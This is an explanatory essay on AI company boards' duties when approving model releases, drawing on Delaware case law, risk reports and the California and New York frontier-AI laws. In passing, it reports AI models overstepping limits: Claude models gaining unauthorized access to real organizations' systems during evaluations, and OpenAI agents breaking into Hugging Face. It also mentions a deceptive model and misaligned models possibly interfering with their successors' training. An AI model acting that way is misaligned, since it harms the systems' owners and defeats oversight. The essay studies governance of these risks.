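- Filters meant to keep transcripts of a deceptive model out of the training data were wrongly configured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

Anthropic found four security incidents involving its models only because OpenAI had disclosed a problem of its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

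These admissions would be uncomfortable for any company to publish, which makes the rest of the report more believable. They also show that a description of a safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard is running. A director who has read them would find it hard to explain accepting the next description without asking what share of traffic each important safeguard covered last month, and who checked.

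Outside review of a risk report gives less assurance than it might appear to. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning but can't discover, for example, that a filter was off. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The review appeared more than two months after the report.

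METR's work on the February report shows that a review of the reasoning alone can reveal what a conclusion rests on. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR points out that Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy. Anthropic's conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) also published its original review, written before Anthropic planned changes to the report, and recommends that readers use that one. Directors should also ask for the original review, because a reviewer's comments on a first draft reveal more than comments on a corrected one.

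### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the risk a company's model poses, whatever other companies do. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. Suppose an AI company's rival already sells a model that finds unknown flaws in web browsers. The company's chief executive tells the board that releasing a similar model changes nothing, because criminals can already use the rival's. On this argument, the marginal risk is close to zero, even though the absolute risk may be high.

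The argument can be right when anyone can already download an equally capable model, because holding back another one then protects nobody and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic adds that, in the longer run, if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real, but warn that a company which may proceed only when its marginal risk is small has an incentive to call it small. Anthropic addresses this by promising to say so when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

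Directors need both figures, as a simple example shows. Suppose each company's safeguards have an independent 10% chance of containing a serious gap that criminals find. With one model on the market, the chance that criminals find a gap in at least one model is 10%. A second company that releases an equally safe model nearly doubles that chance, to 19%. With ten models it is 65%, yet the tenth company adds only about four percentage points and can truthfully call its contribution small, as could the companies just before it. Real gaps are not independent, because one jailbreak may work on several models, in which case the later companies add less.

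The argument also fails for dangers that a rival's product can't replace. A criminal can choose between two models, but a company whose own model sabotages its research is no better off because a rival's model might do the same somewhere else. The argument is little help with the company's own losses either. If a gang uses the model to shut down a hospital, the victims will sue the company that made it, even if the gang could have used another. Directors of an ordinary corporation, who must justify a release by its value to stockholders, should therefore care a great deal about absolute risk.

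Before relying on the argument, a board needs answers to five questions about its rivals:

1. Did the rival's model do as well on the same tests, when testers tried equally hard to draw out its abilities?
2. Who can use it? A model that only approved defenders can use gives most criminals nothing.
3. How hard is it to get past the rival's safeguards?
4. Can the rival withdraw it? If so, the danger that the chief executive treats as permanent could end next week.
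5. How will rivals react to this release?

Boards can easily forget to ask how others will react to a release. In the August report, as Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic acknowledges that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, because other developers copy its models' outputs, its research spreads, and its success attracts investment. A release that speeds up a rival's next model adds more risk than a comparison of today's models would show.

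Much of this information is reasonably available in the legal sense. A company can usually buy access to a rival's public model and test it within days, but it can't test an unreleased model. Unless the rival has announced a date, the claim that it will launch next month anyway is a guess. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. It defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, and an unreleased product hardly fits that description.

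A company with a clear lead can't argue that its model adds little marginal risk, because no rival's model poses the same danger yet. Anthropic has committed that, if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. Its board must also approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

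### Options other than yes and no

Managers who bring a finished model to the board usually want to release it, and a packet that asks only for approval makes refusal look like the sole alternative. Few directors will refuse a product that took a year to build because of a small chance of harm. They might well agree to a two-week delay, or to a month in which only vetted customers have access. A packet should set out at least these options:

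| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General access now | Customers and the company benefit at once | A flaw reaches everyone |
| General access with some abilities blocked | Most users lose little | People may get around the block |
| Limited access | Evidence from real use, with few users to watch | Vetting takes time, and access can leak |
| Staged release | The company can stop between stages | Later stages can become automatic |
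| Delay | Time to test and repair | Lost sales, and users wait |
| Internal use only | The company's own researchers still benefit | Does not remove the risk of misalignment |

Anthropic has used several of these options. It withheld Mythos Preview from general access for an extended period while selected organizations used it under Project Glasswing. According to Mowshowitz, access leaked to a few contractors, who obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with the model, but Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low.

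Anthropic is keeping Model 2 for internal use. It in effect staged the release among its own employees, starting in the parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not selling the model, including that Anthropic built it for specialized internal tasks, so it isn't clear that safety was the deciding factor. Internal use isn't necessarily the cautious choice either, because Anthropic expects the near-term danger from misaligned models to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

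The August report also has a section on benefits, in which Anthropic concludes that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test. As Mowshowitz summarizes them, the benefits are mostly those of having Anthropic at the frontier, such as its safety research, its support for regulation and its publication of information like this. He doubts that the company can be objective about this. Even if the conclusion is right, it would not help a board decide whether to release a particular model on Monday or two weeks later.

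A careful director would surely consider an option important if it removed much of a serious risk without much harm to the business, even though the legal definition of a material fact doesn't mention alternatives. The *Van Gorkom* court criticized a board that never considered asking for more time. For limited and staged access, the packet should also state which results would let the company move to the next stage and which would make it stop. Without these criteria, the directors have in effect approved general access with a slower start.

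### A worked example of the value of waiting

This example and its figures are invented. A company is ready to release a new agent. Its safety team thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent has a serious flaw, which would cost the company $5 billion in claims, repairs and lost business. A further test would catch 60% of such flaws but delay the launch by two weeks, which would cost $30 million.

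The expected loss from the flaw is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. The test would avoid 60% of that, or $60 million. Since waiting costs $30 million, the company comes out $30 million ahead on average. In general, waiting pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a flaw, *d* is the share of flaws that the test catches, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of waiting. With these figures the break-even chance is 1%:

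| Chance of a flaw | Expected loss | Loss the test avoids | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $100 million | $60 million | $30 million | Wait |
| 1% | $50 million | $30 million | $30 million | No difference |
| 0.5% | $25 million | $15 million | $30 million | Release |

Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance in a new kind of product. If the directors consider the two estimates equally likely, they should use the average, 1.25%. The test then avoids an expected loss of $37.5 million, which is still more than waiting costs.

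A board can use the same calculation to decide when to stop testing, so a cautious board need not go on testing forever. If the agent passes the first test, the chance that it has a serious flaw falls from 2% to about 0.8%. A second, equally good test would avoid about $24 million in expected losses but cost another $30 million, so the company should release the agent. The second test would probably be worth even less than that, because it would tend to miss the same flaws as the first.

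Adding limited release as an option can change whether the test is worth running. If the company gives vetted customers access during the two weeks, the cost of waiting falls to $12 million. If those customers are also unlikely to trigger the flaw, the break-even chance falls to 0.4%. A 0.5% chance would then justify the test, although it wouldn't if the company could only launch or wait.

The calculation counts only the company's own losses, but directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh outsiders' interests too. If the flaw would also cost outsiders $5 billion that they never recover, including those losses would halve the break-even chance to 0.5%. An average can hide the risk of disaster. A certain loss of $5 billion and a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 billion have the same average, but only the second might destroy the company. The calculation ignores some drawbacks of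 testing, including false alarms, the cost of repairing any flaw the test finds, and the benefits people would have received from the agent during the delay. It also assumes that managers will act on a bad result.

Delaware courts do not apply this calculation, because they review how directors decided rather than what they chose. It is still useful to a board because it gives managers four questions they have to answer. If managers can't estimate how many flaws the extra test would catch, the board learns that the test's benefit is uncertain.

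### The same release in two board packets

The hypothetical company could present this agent to its board in two ways, using the same facts in both, including the 2% estimate. No rival is about to launch anything, and the company chose the release date itself.

In the first version, the directors receive no papers. At the end of a budget meeting, the chief executive speaks for ten minutes and says that the agent has passed its tests, that it is below every threshold in the company's safety framework, and that a competitor already sells something similar. The chief executive has not read the test results and does not mention the 2% estimate or the further test. The directors approve the launch without asking any questions.

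In the second version, the directors receive a written file five days before the meeting. It opens with a two-page memorandum that gives the 2% estimate and the reasons for it, the calculation above, and four options: release, limited access, staged release and a two-week delay. The rest of the file contains the risk argument, the main test results, the known failures of the safeguards and a comparison with the competitor's model. The head of safety presents the file and answers questions for forty minutes. The minutes record that one director asked what the further test would miss. The directors then decide to launch at once because they think the 2% estimate is too pessimistic.

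The flaw turns out to be real, and the company loses $5 billion. Stockholders sue.

| Legal question | Ten-minute briefing | Written file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the directors know of the 2% estimate and the further test? | No | Yes |
| Were those facts material? | Yes, given a possible $5 billion loss | Yes |
| Were they reasonably available? | Yes, the safety team had them | The directors had them |
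| Can the directors say they relied on an officer? | Doubtful, since the speaker gave only conclusions and didn't know the results | Yes |
| Were they grossly negligent? | Arguably | Almost certainly not |

The directors who received the file are safe from liability even though the calculation favored waiting, because they knew what the further test might catch and had a reason to go ahead without it.

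The outcome for the other directors is less certain. Their meeting resembles the one in *Van Gorkom* in that the speaker did not know the facts, there was no emergency, and one obvious question would have exposed the problem. Their lawyers would answer that directors may trust a chief executive who tells them the tests are complete, and would cite the court's leniency in *Disney*. Even if a court ruled against them, the usual charter exemption would probably spare them from paying damages.

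It would be a mistake to conclude that the writing saved one board and the lack of it endangered the other. The head of safety could have repaired the oral briefing in half a minute:

"We think there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw, which could cost us $5 billion. Two more weeks of testing would catch about 60% of such flaws and cost $30 million. We could give vetted customers access in the meantime. I can explain where each number comes from."

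Directors who heard this and discussed it would probably have made an informed decision, although they would want the minutes to record what they heard. Even a written file can leave directors uninformed if managers send 400 pages the night before the meeting and put the 2% estimate on page 212. Missing the estimate would probably not be gross negligence, so managers have little legal reason to write a shorter file, and directors have to ask for one.

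Even the good file contains only what managers put into it. Suppose one of the engineers who built the agent thinks the chance of a serious flaw is 10%. By that estimate, the further test would avoid an expected loss of $300 million, ten times its cost. The directors will not know that unless someone passes the engineer's estimate up to them.

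## Dissent, bad news and what managers must pass up to the board

The engineer's 10% estimate could change the board's decision even if the directors mostly distrust it. Suppose they think the chance of a serious flaw is 0.5%. That would justify launching at once, because the extra test in that example was worth running only if the chance was above 1%. But a director who gives the engineer a 6% chance of being right should vote to wait, because the combined estimate is slightly over 1%. Directors can't do this calculation if the head of safety has merged everyone's views into a single figure.

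### Disagreement as a material fact

An objection may contain a fact that directors lack, for example that a filter did not run during a test. Whether that fact is material does not depend on who noticed it. But even directors who have every test result learn something from hearing that the person who ran the tests would not release the model, because it shows them that people who understand the evidence draw different conclusions from it.

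The argument that managers must pass such disagreement up runs like this:

1. Directors can't check a model's tests themselves, so they rely on officers.
2. That reliance is reasonable only if officers report candidly.
3. A summary that leaves out a serious objection from a qualified colleague is not candid.
4. So officers must tell the board about serious objections.

The second step is too strong as a matter of law. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on an officer in good faith, even if the officer is misleading them, as long as they have no reason to suspect it. The argument works better as an account of what officers owe the board.

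In the leading cases on informed decisions, senior managers' objections went unreported at both Trans Union and Disney, but only Trans Union's directors lost. Disney's committee already had the crucial figure, so unreported objections seem to matter most when the directors also lack the facts behind them.

### Haley and the undisclosed pay proposal

In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a fact that a chief executive had kept from his board. In 2015 the consulting firm Towers Watson agreed to merge with Willis, an insurance broker. John Haley, Towers's chief executive, led the negotiations and was going to run the merged company. According to the complaint, an investor in Willis showed Haley a pay proposal for the new job that could have raised his pay about fivefold, and Haley did not tell the Towers board. When Towers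 stockholders objected to the merger terms, Haley renegotiated them.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, partly because directors would expect the head of a larger company to earn more. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a reasonable director could have considered the proposal important, because Haley had discussed a specific and very large sum while he was bargaining for Towers. The court ruled before trial and assumed the allegations were true.

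The difference between a general expectation and a specific fact also matters for model releases. Telling directors that "some staff are worried" does not tell them that the head of biology testing considers the main test invalid. But Haley had a personal stake in the merger, and the rule in his case concerns people who hide a personal interest. A head of safety who plays down a colleague's objection usually has no comparable stake, though a large bonus for launching by a certain date might come close.

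### McDonald's and the officer's duty to report

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) dealt more directly with what officers must report. David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* describes his job as providing a "safe and respectful workplace." Stockholders alleged that his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, that he harassed employees himself, and that he did not report the problem to the directors. Workers filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and walked out in 30 cities, and later filed a second round of complaints and went on strike in ten cities.

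Laster held that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight much like the directors' duty, although it generally covers only their own areas. They must try in good faith to set up systems that bring them the information the board needs. When they see a red flag, they must deal with it or report it upward. An officer with credible evidence that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it because it falls under another department.

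For an officer, a red flag includes information that the board would wish to have. That would cover many serious objections to a release, including some that would not count as red flags for the board itself. A head of safety who hears from the biology team that a test was invalid would normally have to resolve the problem or tell someone more senior. Telling the chief executive might satisfy this duty, so the objection could still fail to reach the board.

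An officer is liable only for acting in bad faith. A head of safety who considers a safety objection, honestly thinks it is wrong and leaves it out of the board packet has probably not breached the duty. One who leaves it out because the board might delay the launch faces a much greater risk of liability, though the two omissions look the same from outside the company.

The case ended without a finding that anyone had breached a duty. In a second opinion, in March 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against the directors. After learning of the problem, managers had reported to a board committee on new training, a hotline for restaurant workers and other reforms. The court dismissed the claim against Fairhurst in a later order because the stockholders had not first asked the board to sue him.

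### Brewer and the lawyer's complaint

In *Brewer v. Turner*, McCormick (2025) ruled on an objection that reached a board. From August 2018 to July 2021, Regions Bank approved some purchases when customers had enough money to cover them, let other payments go through first, and then charged overdraft fees because the balance had fallen. In 2022 the bank agreed to pay $191 million in refunds and penalties after a federal regulator found the fees illegal.

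In November 2019 the board's audit committee received a draft lawsuit from Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel. Lee wrote that he had urged the bank to stop charging the fees, that the working group reviewing them had no power to end them, and that executives were delaying the change until they could replace the revenue. The bank quickly settled with Lee and hired a law firm to review the fees. In December the directors heard that the changes would take another 14 to 18 months.

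McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, allowed the oversight claim to proceed. The directors argued that they had hired lawyers and were already planning to change the fees, so they were at worst slow. McCormick answered that hiring a lawyer does not excuse a board by itself, and that "delay can be intentional." Her treatment of the different warnings is the most useful part of the ruling for deciding which objections matter:

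| Warning | What it told the directors | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters from US senators, 2017 and 2020 | Senators wanted information, and later asked many banks to suspend fees during the pandemic | Not a red flag |
| A regulator's order against another bank, January 2019 | That bank had mostly broken different rules | Not a red flag on its own |
| A Federal Reserve bulletin, July 2018 | Fees of this kind could be unfair | Probably not a red flag on its own |
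| Lee's complaint, November 2019 | Regions' own fees were illegal, and executives were delaying the remedy | Red flag |

The complaint also gave the earlier bulletin more weight, because the directors could now see how it applied to their bank. The court dismissed the claims against four directors who had left before the complaint arrived, but allowed those against thirteen who were on the board at the time to proceed.

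In *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, Weinstein, Richter and Ranga point out that Delaware courts had often declined to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, because an accusation does not prove wrongdoing. They think Lee's complaint counted as one partly because his job had been to assess legal risk and partly because his claims were detailed. Yim and colleagues see the bank's apparent decision to put revenue ahead of compliance as a critical difference from the 2026 Boeing case.

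McCormick's ruling is preliminary, and she accepted that the directors' criticisms of Lee's credibility might eventually succeed. The directors' attempt at an early appeal failed in December 2025 (Delaware Supreme Court, *Turner v. Brewer*).

If an AI company's head of biology testing wrote to the board that a release would break a law, and explained how, their position would be close to Lee's. If they wrote instead that a lawful release was too dangerous, the directors would have an important reason to hesitate, but a court might treat the danger as a business risk. The objection could still be material to an informed decision if the directors were about to vote on the release.

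*Brewer* also gives managers a bad incentive. The thirteen directors are still in the case because they were on the board when the complaint arrived, so a manager might think that keeping such a complaint from the board protects its directors. *McDonald's* is a partial remedy, since an officer who deliberately withholds one may be personally liable.

### Reasons not to pass everything up

Directors learn almost nothing from hearing only that somebody objected to a report, because large organizations always contain dissent. Anthropic, for example, promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. If each of them independently had only a 2% chance of objecting to a sound report, there would be a 98% chance of at least one objection, and four objections on average.

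An objection from a particular person can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the head of biology testing objects to half of the models that turn out to have a serious flaw and to 5% of those that don't. If the chance of a serious flaw was 2% beforehand, an objection raises it to about 17%. These figures are invented, and few companies have released enough models to measure anyone's record. But they show why it would be a mistake to ignore all dissent just because some is inevitable.

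A board can also receive too many objections. If a packet contained forty, directors would have less time for the four that mattered. Managers could even hide a serious objection among trivial ones.

Objections can be tactical too. A researcher may want more computing power for a rival project, or a manager may want credit for having predicted trouble. Lee had lost a promotion to a woman, and he accused the bank of discrimination in the same document that warned about the fees. A tactical motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but the fees were illegal whatever Lee wanted. Weinstein and colleagues cite a 2022 case, *Garfield v. Allen*, in which the court suggested that even a letter from a stockholder preparing to sue could put directors on notice. The judge recognized that this would let plaintiffs manufacture red flags, but thought the important question was whether the directors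 knew of a serious problem.

Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that a duty to forward dissent could discourage people from writing it down. Regions produced about 20,000 pages after a stockholder demanded records. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that engineers raise doubts in conversation, and engineers may soften their written doubts if they expect the chief executive to read them. Oral dissent is also legally risky, because directors who carefully considered an objection will have trouble proving that they did.

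### Which objections should reach the directors

These problems call for a filter. A board could ask three questions about each objection:

1. Is the objector responsible for the subject?
2. Is the claim specific enough for someone to check?
3. If the claim is right, could it change the decision?

An objection should go to the board before the vote if the answer is yes to at least one of the first two questions and yes or possibly to the third. The third question is a practical version of the ordinary definition of a material fact. The first two cover the qualities that set Lee's complaint apart from the senators' letters. No Delaware court has adopted this rule.

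| Objection to a release | Responsible? | Specific? | Could change the decision? | Send it up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of biology testing: we tested an older version of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of cyber testing: I would not release this, but I can't prove why | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes, in a sentence or two |
| Product engineer: a filter isn't running on some traffic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless staff fix and retest it first |
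| Head of safeguards: the refusal rate is 91%, not 92% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sales manager: the whole industry is moving too fast | No | No | No | No |

The cyber expert is the difficult case because experienced people sometimes notice a problem before they can explain it, and a rule that demanded proof would exclude them. But a board can do little with unexplained unease except ask what further test would settle the question, so managers need only report it in a sentence or two.

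A head of safety who has recommended release should not decide alone whether a colleague's objection to it is serious enough to go to the board. The company's general counsel or someone on the staff of the board's safety committee could make that decision. The objector should write, or at least approve, the summary that directors read, because "I would not release this" can easily become "some residual concerns" in someone else's summary. A one-line list of the objections left out would let directors ask about any that look important.

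### OpenAI's board before November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, so they had no stockholders who could sue them under these cases. Their dispute with Sam Altman nevertheless produced an unusually detailed account of what an AI company's board did and did not hear about releases, though much of that account is contested.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody told the board about ChatGPT before it launched in November 2022, and that the directors learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had on multiple occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working.

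Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives two examples involving a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. An OpenAI director learned of this from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Microsoft first denied to the *New York Times* that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some of them had included results from an early version, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

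Altman said in May 2024 that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, wrote in *The Economist* that they did not accept the claims of Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming." OpenAI also pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety.

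The WilmerHale finding explains why the directors fired Altman but does not settle whether they had accurate information about safety approvals. Taylor and Summers have a reasonable point about ChatGPT, because a director in 2022 could have seen a chat window for an existing model as a minor release. The alleged errors about safety approvals would be more serious if they happened, because directors who believe an expert body has approved something are likely to stop asking about it.

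Ilya Sutskever, who was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, gave a sworn deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Many of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever acknowledged that he knew some of what he wrote only secondhand, and said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

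The directors had good reason to take the memo seriously because Sutskever was senior, but also to check it because he relied on secondhand evidence. They received it in the fall of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch, when it could still affect Altman's job but was too late to affect that release. The employee in the hallway made a specific claim that the directors could verify in a day, but they heard it only because the employee happened to meet one of them.

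### Staff channels and the date of the decision

AI companies have since set up more formal channels. In March 2024 OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. In an open letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization. California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

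Anthropic publishes unusually precise rules about what its board receives. Staff can report possible violations of its safety framework anonymously or by name, and they have a choice of recipients. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

| Channel | What the board receives | When |
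| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: reports of possible violations | An update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones | Every quarter |
| Anthropic: substantiated reports involving a material safety risk | A notification | Promptly |
| Anthropic: reports about the officer responsible for the framework | The report can go to a director | When the employee sends it |
| Anthropic: internal feedback on a Risk Report | The feedback, the report and the decision | Promptly after the chief executive and the responsible officer approve the report |
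| OpenAI: reports of violations under its April 2025 framework | No set update | No set date |
| Boeing after its reforms: employees' safety reports | Regular updates on the program | At safety committee meetings |

Anthropic's quarterly updates help directors spot patterns. If they see five complaints about the same filter in one quarter, they can ask why nobody has fixed it. But the updates are a poor way to learn about an objection to a particular release. If an employee objects two weeks before a launch and the board receives an update every 90 days, there is only about a 16% chance that an update will arrive in those two weeks. The promise of prompt notice helps with the worst cases, but Anthropic must first decide that the report is substantiated, and a three-week investigation would finish after the launch.

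Anthropic's channel for reporting violations also does not fit most disagreement about releases. An engineer who believes that Anthropic followed its framework exactly, but that the model is still too dangerous to release, has no violation to report. OpenAI's channel has the same problem, as do the complaint procedures that public companies must have for accounting matters.

Anthropic's rule on internal feedback comes closer to solving this because directors receive the reviewers' comments as well as the finished report. Managers may revise a report in response to criticism, so the comments can show directors which conclusions changed and which objections remain. But directors receive them after the chief executive and the responsible officer have decided, except when marginal risk plays a major part and the board must approve the report. Even then, Anthropic does not specify whether the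 internal feedback comes with the report. Many releases also happen between Risk Reports.

Dissent that reaches the board after launch is still useful if the company can withdraw the model. Directors who learn a week after launch that the head of cyber testing objected can ask for new tests or restrict access. This will be harder than delaying the launch would have been, because customers have started to depend on the model and the chief executive has announced it. If the company has published the weights, the objection can only help with the next release.

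A board can hear dissent before it votes without setting up another hotline. A week before the vote, the general counsel could ask the people who lead the work on biology, cyber, alignment, safeguards and security whether they would release the model, and what evidence would change their minds. Each would write a half-page answer, which would go into the board packet unedited. Employees could send later objections to the chair of the safety committee, who could postpone the vote for a day if an objection passed the three-question test.

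## Disclosure laws for frontier AI and the board's knowledge of compliance

Directors may accept a lot of danger if they do so honestly and on good information, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. An employee's warning that a release would be illegal therefore limits their choices more than a warning that a lawful release is too dangerous. Until 2026 this distinction mattered little for model releases, because few laws dealt with them directly. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has a voluntary code based on binding duties.

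### Massey and profitable lawbreaking

The clearest Delaware statement of the rule came from a case about Massey Energy, whose Upper Big Branch coal mine exploded in April 2010, killing 29 people. Before the explosion, Massey had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over willful safety violations and falsified evidence. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had publicly called it silly to think that government regulators knew more about mine safety than he did. Stockholders alleged that the directors let him put coal production ahead of obeying the law.

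In 2011, stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop Massey's merger with a rival, Alpha. Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell opinion, let the merger go ahead but thought the oversight claims would probably have survived a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company obey it.

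Massey's directors answered that the company's violation rate was close to the industry average, and that total violations had risen only because inspectors had become stricter. Strine thought these points would have to be weighed at trial, but could not end the case early given Massey's record. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims without a trial in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, because the stockholders had lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf when the merger closed.

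The rule can require a test that a cost-benefit calculation would reject. If the chance of a serious flaw is 0.5%, the two-week test in the earlier example avoids $15 million in expected losses and costs $30 million, so a board would reasonably skip it. Suppose, however, that the company has promised the test in a framework it must follow by law, and the maximum fine is $1 million. Skipping the test still leaves the company $14 million ahead on average. But directors who skip it for that reason have chosen to break the law for profit. That is a breach of loyalty, which the charter exemption from damages does not cover.

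Strine was answering scholars such as Melvin Eisenberg, who, by Strine's account, had argued that a director can knowingly have a company break the law and still be loyal to it. That view has some merit, since few people would call directors disloyal because their delivery company deliberately parks illegally and budgets for the tickets. Strine, however, made no exception for small fines. A judge might still excuse a late filing, but a skipped safety test would be much harder to excuse. But directors who believe their lawyers' advice that a shorter test satisfies the framework are not knowingly breaking the law, even if a court later disagrees.

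### Three sets of rules

The main provisions compare as follows in December 2026:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are in force |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
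| Document due by release | Public report summarizing risk assessments | Same | Report on the model to the EU's AI Office |
| Who inside must see what | Officers and directors see staff disclosures every quarter | No similar rule | A supervisory or other independent body oversees risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None under the code; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher, under the Act |

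### California's SB 53

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints the act as the governor signed it on September 29, 2025. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, and a company relying on the reprint should check for later amendments.

The 10²⁶ threshold applies to the number of computing operations used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Because it is based on computation rather than ability, directors can't assume that their company's strongest model exceeds it. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation. The legislature anticipated this and directed a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

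A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The act does not require the board to approve the framework or take part in that decision.

The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report can be part of the system card and must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as a release, but giving it to fifty security firms for their daily work presumably does. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every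 three months.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack would probably fall outside the definition however many patients died, so the company could publish a complete report without mentioning that danger.

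The rule on reporting incidents is narrow too. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no known injury, so it would most plausibly be reportable if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deceptive. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

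The act's most direct provision for boards is in its whistleblower section. A large developer must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report concerns anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. The wording covers the disclosures themselves, so a count of complaints alone does not seem to be enough.

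This rule partly fills a gap in Anthropic's published channel, which is for violations of its framework. In California, an employee can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed every rule. The rule also limits the incentive *Brewer* created for managers to protect directors by keeping information from them, because managers can no longer lawfully withhold these disclosures. But a product engineer who notices a broken filter may not have a job that qualifies, and a quarterly update can easily arrive after the launch. The $1 million fine doesn't apply to breaches of this rule. It applies to failures to publish required documents or report incidents, false statements, and breaches of the company's own framework, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

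### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the changes, and much of its wording matches SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the official online version, gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date. The act will not yet cover a board approving a release in December 2026, but a board planning a January launch should prepare for it.

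Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the act, and the attorney general can enforce parts of it. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reprinted by Public.Law, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years.

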